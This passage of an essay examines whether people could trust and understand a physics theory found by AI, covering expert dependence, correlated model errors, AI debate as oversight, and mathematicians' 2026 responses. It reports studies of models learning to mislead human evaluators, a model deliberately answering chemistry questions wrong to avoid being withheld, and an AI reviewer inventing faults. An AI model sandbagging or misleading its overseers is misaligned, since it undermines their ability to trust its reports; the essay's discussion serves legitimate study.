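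AI could make the search for alternative theories much more thorough. If machines examined millions of candidates and found only one consistent with known physics, that would be stronger evidence for it than a few hundred physicists failing to think of a second. But the search would cover only theories that the machines could formulate, and people would have to trust the machines to report any rivals they found.

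### Relying on experts

People already depend on experts whose reasons they cannot check. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig discussed a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done the whole experiment alone. Each had good reasons to rely on the others but did not have the others' evidence. Hardwig concluded that it can be more rational to trust an expert than to think for oneself, and that perhaps only the group as a whole knows the result. This kind of trust requires an expert to be honest and careful as well as skilled.

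Tyler Burge applied a similar idea to machines in *Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds* (1998). A mathematician who follows a long proof relies on memory for the earlier steps without first having to prove that memory is reliable. Burge argued that people may rely in the same way on what other people and computers tell them, unless they have a reason to doubt it, because an intelligible message normally comes from a rational source. If he is right, Tymoczko was wrong to think that using a computer turns mathematics into an experimental science.

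Burge's argument works better for Lean than for a language model. It supports trusting an intelligible statement by default, but only if there is no reason to doubt it. There is a reason to doubt language models, because they produce clear and confident statements that are false, so being intelligible is no longer much of a sign that a statement is true.

Paul Humphreys described the difficulty in *The Philosophical Novelty of Computer Simulation Methods* (2009). He called a process epistemically opaque to someone who does not know all the steps that matter to its result, and essentially opaque if that person could never know them, given the kind of being they are. A calculation with a trillion steps is essentially opaque to a human, even if each step is simple.

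In *Grounds for Trust* (2018), Juan Durán and Nico Formanek argued that people can justifiably trust a process they cannot fully follow if it is reliable. They wrote that researchers can judge a program's reliability by testing it against known answers, changing its inputs slightly to see whether the results hold up, looking at its past successes and failures, and drawing on expert knowledge. People do much of this with weather forecasts.

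A track record is limited evidence, however. If a machine has answered 300 independent questions without a mistake, its true error rate could still be about 1 percent, because a machine with that error rate would have about a 5 percent chance of a perfect score. The new question also has to resemble the old ones. Chandra and colleagues chose problems with checkable answers, so GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on them is only weak evidence that it would be right about a theory of quantum gravity that nobody can test.

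### What changes when the expert is a machine

A second opinion from another AI model is worth less than it appears, because models often make the same mistakes. Human experts differ more in their training and interests, so one often notices what another missed. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues found that on one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. With four options to choose from, unrelated mistakes would match about a third of the time. More accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

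Developers also train models to give answers that people approve of, which are not always correct. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues measured the effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They trained models on human approval, without telling them to mislead anyone, and gave evaluators a few minutes to judge each answer. The training did not make the models better at the tasks, but it made people more likely to accept wrong answers, by 24 percentage points for questions about long texts and 18 for programming.

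The same problem appears in mathematics. In 2025 Ivo Petrov and colleagues altered competition theorems to make them false and asked models to prove them. GPT-5, the best model they tested, offered a "proof" 29 percent of the time. Later models are much stronger at mathematics, but a physicist who asks one to confirm a favourite theory should still worry about false confirmation.

Deliberate deception is a more speculative danger for physics, though researchers have produced it in artificial tests. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research described a model that read in a document that it would not be released if it did too well at chemistry. It then deliberately answered some chemistry questions wrong. A machine trying to keep people dependent on it, or to steer what they built, could in principle give wrong answers about physics too.

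Some checks work even when the machine is dishonest. A proof checker's kernel still rejects invalid steps, and the machine cannot change what a telescope records. Dixon's check of the nine-loop amplitude did not depend on anyone's honesty either. Honesty matters most for an untestable theory with no formal proof, because people would have little to rely on except the machine's word.

### Can AI systems check each other?

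In *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue for opposite answers while a person decides which has won. Suppose the systems disagree about the total of 1,024 numbers. The judge asks each for the totals of the first and second halves. They must disagree about at least one half, so they divide that half again. After ten divisions they disagree about a single number, which the judge can look up. Irving and colleagues showed that, with perfect play on both sides, a judge limited to quick calculations could settle any question in PSPACE by judging such a debate.

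Real arguments are harder to divide into separate steps. In later trials with human debaters, Beth Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater could build a long argument out of plausible steps. The honest opponent might know that the conclusion was wrong and still be unable to find the bad step. In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras designed a form of debate that avoids this problem in theory, as long as the right answer does not depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of the steps. That condition could easily fail in a derivation, where one wrong sign can make the result wrong.

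Experiments with debate have been encouraging when the judge lacks information. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues had models debate questions about stories that the judges had not read. Human judges chose the right answer 88 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent without help. But a judge of quantum gravity would have all the information and still be unable to follow the argument, which is probably harder to fix. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), by Joshua Engels and colleagues, estimated how often weaker systems could successfully supervise much stronger ones. Of the several games it tested, the estimate was 52 percent for debate and 10 percent for finding a flaw that the stronger system had hidden in computer code.

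AI reviewers have a more practical record. In late 2025 DeepSeek trained one model to find faults in proofs and used its verdicts to train another to write proofs. At first the reviewer learned to give the right score while inventing faults, so the developers added another model to check the faults it reported. The resulting system scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, a very difficult university mathematics contest. Competition problems have agreed solutions, though. Li and colleagues' AI graders had no such solutions to check against, and they disagreed about how many open problems Astra had solved.

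AI reviewers can still be useful if people use them to find possible mistakes rather than to certify that there are none. A false alarm takes up some of an expert's time, but a real mistake is often easy to confirm once someone has pointed it out. The experts who set Chandra and colleagues' problems found errors of their own this way.

### How trust decays along a chain

Confidence in a machine's theory would depend on many judgments. For a theory of quantum gravity, people might have to be right about all of these:

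1. The formal definitions mean what physicists intend.
2. The proof that the theory is consistent is valid.
3. The machine has correctly calculated what an experiment should find.
4. The experimenters have measured what they think they have.
5. No rival theory predicts the same result.

If people are 95 percent sure of each link, every link is needed, and failures are independent, their confidence in the whole chain should be

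0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77

or 77 percent. If failures are not independent, it could be anywhere from 75 percent, when no two links ever fail together, to 95 percent, when they always do. Long chains are much worse. If each of ten generations of AI systems had to vouch for the next, at 95 percent each, about 60 percent would remain.

Extra checks on the same link reduce the chance that a mistake gets through. Two independent reviewers who each miss 5 percent of mistakes will together miss only one in 400. But if the second reviewer also misses four-fifths of the mistakes that the first misses, together they will miss one in 25. So a Lean kernel written in a different programming language, or a human specialist, can catch more of the remaining mistakes than another copy of the same model.

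Formal verification can make the second link almost certain, which raises overall confidence from 77 to about 81 percent. If nobody can distinguish a theory from its rivals, the last link is much weaker than the others. If people are only 50 percent sure of that link, overall confidence is about 41 percent, and even perfect checks of the other four could not raise it above 50.

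## Would people understand a theory that a machine found?

Even if physicists were almost certain that a machine's theory of quantum gravity was true, they might not understand it. A person can learn from a reliable expert that a theory is true, and can use it by putting numbers into its formulas, without understanding why it gives the answers it does.

Something like this happened in mathematics in the summer of 2026. The Jacobian conjecture is about rules that move the points of space using formulas that contain only sums and products of the coordinates. According to the conjecture, any such rule that can be reversed close to every point can also be reversed for the whole of space. Anthropic's model Fable found a counterexample in three dimensions. Weinreich (2026), in *The crisis of AI-generated mathematics*, notes that people can easily verify it by hand but have much more trouble seeing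 where it came from. Within a week, mathematicians had posted dozens of follow-up papers, many of them written with AI. They knew the conjecture was false and were already using the counterexample before they understood much about it.

### Seeing what a theory implies

In *Understanding Scientific Understanding* (2017), the Dutch philosopher Henk de Regt calls a theory intelligible to scientists if they can recognize its characteristic consequences without doing the exact calculation. This test of understanding doesn't rely on anyone's feeling of insight.

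The standard theory of gases is a good example. A gas consists of an enormous number of molecules that fly about and bounce off the walls of their container, and its pressure is the combined force of these impacts. If you squeeze the gas into half the space without changing the molecules' speed, they hit each patch of wall twice as often, so the pressure doubles. If you leave the space alone and double their speed, they hit the wall twice as often and twice as hard, so the pressure goes up four times. The exact formula agrees:

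pV = ⅓Nmv²

Here p is the pressure, V the volume, N the number of molecules, m the mass of each one and v their typical speed.

Someone who had only the formula could get the same two answers by putting in the numbers. But someone who understands the theory can also see where the formula will go wrong, which the formula alone doesn't show. In a highly compressed gas, the molecules take up much of the room, so they have less empty space to cross and hit the walls more often. The real pressure is therefore higher than the formula predicts.

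De Regt stresses that intelligibility depends on the scientist's skills as well as on the theory. In 1884 Lord Kelvin, one of the leading physicists of his day, told an audience in Baltimore that he could not understand a thing until he could make a mechanical model of it, so he could not understand the electromagnetic theory of light. Undergraduates now learn that theory without a mechanical model. Nobody can picture quantum mechanics either, but physicists understand it by de Regt's test, because experts can often tell roughly what will happen before they calculate it.

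### Instrument, inspiration or teacher

In *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (2022), Mario Krenn and colleagues built on de Regt's idea to describe three ways computers could help people understand nature. One is to serve as a microscope that shows people what no experiment can. Early in the Covid pandemic, for example, researchers simulated the virus's spike protein atom by atom. The simulations suggested that two of the sugar molecules on the protein help hold it open, in the position that lets it attach to a human cell. Laboratory tests supported this.

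A computer can also be a source of inspiration, by producing something surprising that people then explain. This happened to Krenn with Melvin, a program he wrote to design experiments with light. One of its designs seemed to produce more entanglement than it should. Krenn eventually saw that the design lined up the paths of photons from different crystals so that nobody could tell which crystal a photon came from. His group turned this trick into a general method.

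In both of these roles, only people do the understanding. Krenn and colleagues wrote in 2022 that no machine was yet an "agent of understanding", meaning one that understands things itself. They wanted such a machine to meet de Regt's standard and be able to pass on what it had understood. In their test, a teacher, who may be a person or a machine, explains a theory to a human student. A referee then questions the teacher and student separately about what the theory implies in various situations. If the referee can't tell from the quality of the explanations whether the teacher was human, the teacher counts as understanding the theory.

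The best models of late 2026 might well pass this test on textbook physics. The test would be harder to apply to a theory that only a machine had found, because there would be no human teacher to compare the machine with and no referee who already knew the theory. But one could still check whether the student can predict roughly what the machine will calculate.

### The strange detectors

Krenn's work with Yehonathan Drori and Rana Adhikari on gravitational-wave detectors shows how much people can learn from a machine that gives results without explanations. Existing detectors such as LIGO split a laser beam and send the halves down two long arms at right angles. A passing gravitational wave stretches one arm and squeezes the other, which changes the light that comes out when the beams meet again. Physicists have improved this arrangement for decades, but have tried only a tiny fraction of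 the ways to combine lasers and mirrors.

*Digital Discovery of Interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (2023; journal publication 2025) describes a computer search for other detector designs. The search started from a large grid of mirrors, lasers and other parts, each with adjustable properties such as how much light a mirror reflects. Setting a mirror to reflect nothing effectively removes it, so the computer could change the whole layout by adjusting numbers. It repeatedly worked out which small changes would make the simulated detector more sensitive and made them. A search like this can get stuck at a mediocre design, so the computer ran it from many random starting points. It then removed parts that made little difference.

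The best designs would let astronomers observe a volume of space up to 50 times larger than the leading human design for the next generation of detectors would. Volume grows as the cube of distance, so they would see up to about 3.7 times as far. The gain varies with the kind of signal, and all the figures come from simulations because nobody has built any of these detectors.

Adhikari told Quanta Magazine in 2025 that the computer's designs had at first looked like an incomprehensible mess, with none of the symmetry that people prefer. It took his team months to explain one of the oddest features, an extra kilometres-long ring where light circulates before leaving the detector. The ring seemed to reduce quantum noise by a method that Russian physicists had worked out decades earlier but nobody had tried. The team could not explain every design, so it published 50 of them as a "zoo" for other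 physicists to study.

This is encouraging, but the detectors were easier to understand than a new theory of gravity would be. The computer had rearranged familiar parts that obey known laws, so Adhikari's team already had the theory it needed to explain the designs. With quantum gravity, people would be trying to understand the theory itself.

### Crumbs from the table

Krenn has said that working out what machines have done will become a prominent part of science. Ted Chiang imagined in 2000 what it might be like if scientists did nothing else. His short story "Catching crumbs from the table", published in *Nature*, is written as an editorial in a journal that has received no original research for 25 years. Genetically altered "metahumans" now make all the discoveries and share them directly from brain to brain. Ordinary scientists can't receive these messages, so they study rough translations,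 take apart metahuman inventions and observe metahuman laboratories from a distance. The editor argues that this is still worthwhile, partly because humans may notice uses that the metahumans have overlooked.

GPT-5.2 Pro's result on gravitons suggests how people could start to fall behind in checking a machine's work. According to Latent Space's *Doing Vibe Physics*, the model generated the result in less than three days, and the physicists spent three weeks verifying it. If that ratio held, people would need at least seven years to check each year of such a machine's work, and a second machine would double the amount to check.

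The history of physics is more encouraging, because following a theory is usually much easier than finding it, and theories get easier to follow as people rewrite them. James Clerk Maxwell's 1865 paper on electromagnetism had 20 equations, which Oliver Heaviside later reduced to the four that students learn today. In his Nobel lecture, Richard Feynman described comparing results with Murray Slotnick, a physicist who had spent six months calculating how electrons scatter off neutrons. Feynman had done the calculation the night before with his new methods. He had the general answer, while Slotnick had worked out only the special case in which the electron's momentum hardly changes.

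AI can sometimes do this rewriting too, as it did with the gluon amplitudes. One expression it shortened had filled a quarter of a page, with 32 terms, each the product of four complicated factors. According to Latent Space, the special case in which the expression holds makes intuitive sense in hindsight, because it amounts to one particle decaying into all the others.

A proof can be hard to follow even when its author is human and wants to explain it. In 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki posted hundreds of pages that he said proved the abc conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers. Cohn (2026) argues in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* that even if the proof is valid, it has had little of the impact one would hope for, because most mathematicians have never understood it. Cohn finds AI models much better at solving problems than at explaining their solutions, which are often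 cryptic and needlessly complicated.

### When no rewriting would help

On the strict reading, a theory could exist that people would never understand, however well a machine explained it. Chiang's story is closer to the practical reading, on which people are too slow to keep up. His human scientists are hopelessly behind, but they do learn from the metahumans and could presumably learn more with better translations and more time.

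The theories that people have successfully rewritten are weaker evidence against the strict reading than they seem, because people also found all of them. At least one person had therefore understood each theory before anyone made it easier. A theory that a machine found would be a fairer test. So far, people have understood the gluon formula and the detector's extra ring, but this is only mild evidence against the strict reading because both belong to physics that people already knew.

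A theory could also be too long to rewrite in a form that one person could learn. The equations of general relativity and of the known particles fit on a single page. Even if the shortest statement of quantum gravity filled a thousand books, many people could each learn a part. They might also understand an approximation that works for most purposes, just as engineers understand the pressure of a gas without following each molecule. General relativity would be one such approximation to any correct theory of quantum gravity, so people would start with some understanding of it.

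### Believing that one understands

People may also fail to notice that they don't understand a theory. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday objects such as zips and flush toilets. People lowered their ratings after trying to explain how the objects work. Believing that others understand something can also make people overestimate their own understanding. In 2016 Steven Sloman and Nathaniel Rabb gave people descriptions of invented natural phenomena. Those who read that scientists could explain the phenomena rated their own understanding higher, although they had not seen any explanation.

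In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024), the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist M. J. Crockett argue that scientists who rely on AI may believe they understand the world in more depth than they do. Scientists may also think they are exploring every possible hypothesis when they are exploring only those that AI tools can test, or think that an AI has no point of view when it has learned from the work of particular people. Messeri and Crockett fear that scientists will produce more research while understanding less.

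Their article presents an argument and does not measure how common these illusions are among scientists. But conditions in physics would encourage such illusions. A language model can give a fluent account of any theory, including a wrong one, and agents are much better at finishing calculations than at choosing which ones matter. Physicists could easily come to favour theories of gravity in which agents can calculate a lot.

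Weinreich sees the problem even in how mathematicians dealt with Fable's counterexample. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, posted a "digestion" of it on his blog to make it easier to understand, and disclosed that AI had generated the ideas in his post. Weinreich compares this to a chess novice who plays two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. The novice is sure of one win or two draws, but has only passed moves between the grandmasters.

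That seems too harsh on Tao, because a student who learns from a textbook also gets the ideas from someone else. A student is more than a messenger if they can answer a question that the book does not cover. But people gain that ability mainly by working things out for themselves, which Cohn insists no teacher, however skilled, can do for them. AI may take away much of this practice. Chandra and colleagues note that supervisors often have new graduate students adapt a published calculation to a slightly different case, because it teaches them the literature and the techniques. This is the kind of problem that GPT-6 Astra solved for a couple of dollars.

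### Two statements by mathematicians

Mathematicians had to face these questions before physicists did, and in 2026 they issued two large public statements. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) came out on 2 June, after a conference in the Netherlands and eight months of drafting, with the International Mathematical Union's endorsement. The declaration seeks to protect several things mathematicians value, including reliable proofs, proper credit and the freedom to choose their own problems. It warns that companies might steer research towards questions that suit their machines, and that "broader understanding of the field may be permanently lost".

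The group asked mathematicians to disclose the tools they use, take full responsibility for the results, and give credit only to people. It asked professional bodies to consider requiring a human description of the central argument in any machine-generated proof, and to support research laboratories independent of industry. It also asked governments to regulate AI companies and pay for public computing, and the companies to let their staff speak openly about company policy.

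The other statement, shorter and angrier, came on 11 September, three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result. In it, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published the declaration that Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. About 8,000 people had endorsed it by late September, according to Weinreich. The medallists argue that solving a famous problem used to be a reliable sign of new insight. Other mathematicians would then spend years discussing and simplifying the solution, until ideally any graduate student could learn it from a textbook. They say AI companies treat the solution as the goal and announce it so quickly that nobody has time to isolate the new ideas or credit earlier work. Hugo Duminil-Copin, one of the signatories, says in Hindustan Times' *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI’s methods* that being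 airdropped on the summit of Everest is very different from climbing it. The same article reports that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper is 166 pages long and contains little of the usual explanation.

People can learn a great deal from failing to solve a problem. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem when he was about 11. He wrote down the cubes 0, 1, 8, 27 and 64 and took the differences between neighbours, getting 1, 7, 19 and 37. The differences between those are 6, 12 and 18, and the next differences are all 6. He got nowhere with the theorem, but he discovered that if you keep taking differences of nth powers, they eventually all equal n!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n.

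The medallists called for urgent action but proposed almost nothing specific. M. Levent Doğan, a researcher in Munich, criticized them for this in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). He agrees that mathematics is about understanding, but points out that universities have for decades rewarded people for how many papers they publish. He thinks it would be strange to blame machines for becoming very good at producing what universities reward. His criticism is fair, and a proposal from Weinreich, who opposes any use of AI in mathematics, would partly address it. Anyone who could show that they understood a result as well as an author would could claim co-ownership of it, even years after publication. This would give mathematicians a reason to spend time understanding a machine's proof.

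### If the predictions work

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, takes the opposite side in Proofs and Prompts, calling understanding "in some sense, a luxury". Mathematicians already build on theorems they have never fully digested, and nobody misses the skill that navigators once needed to find their longitude. General anaesthesia is an even better example. Surgeons have relied on it since 1846, although scientists still do not agree on exactly how it causes unconsciousness, and a patient would be foolish to refuse an operation for that reason. If a machine's theory always gave the right answer, people could likewise benefit from it without understanding it.

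Cohn answers that usefulness and understanding can't be separated like this, because people who don't understand a subject don't know what to ask. Someone with only the gas formula would have no reason to wonder whether the size of the molecules matters. Understanding also helps people solve further problems. In 2016 Maryna Viazovska solved the problem of finding the densest way to pack spheres in eight dimensions, which Cohn had worked on for years. Cohn and three others could see how her idea worked, and within about a week the five of them had solved the problem in 24 dimensions. Knowing only that the eight-dimensional packing was the densest would not have helped them do this.

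Nguyen could reply that a machine might both ask the next question and solve the 24-dimensional problem. If machines become good enough at choosing questions, people may no longer need understanding to make progress, though they would still need some to decide which kinds of progress they wanted.

The case for accepting a theory that no person understands is unusually weak for quantum gravity. People accept an anaesthetic whose workings are a mystery because they need the operation, but nobody has a comparable use for a theory whose distinctive effects appear at the Planck scale. Knowing what dark energy will do to the universe billions of years from now also has no practical use today. Physicists work on these problems mostly because they want to understand the answers, so a theory that only a machine understood would not give them most of what they were looking for.
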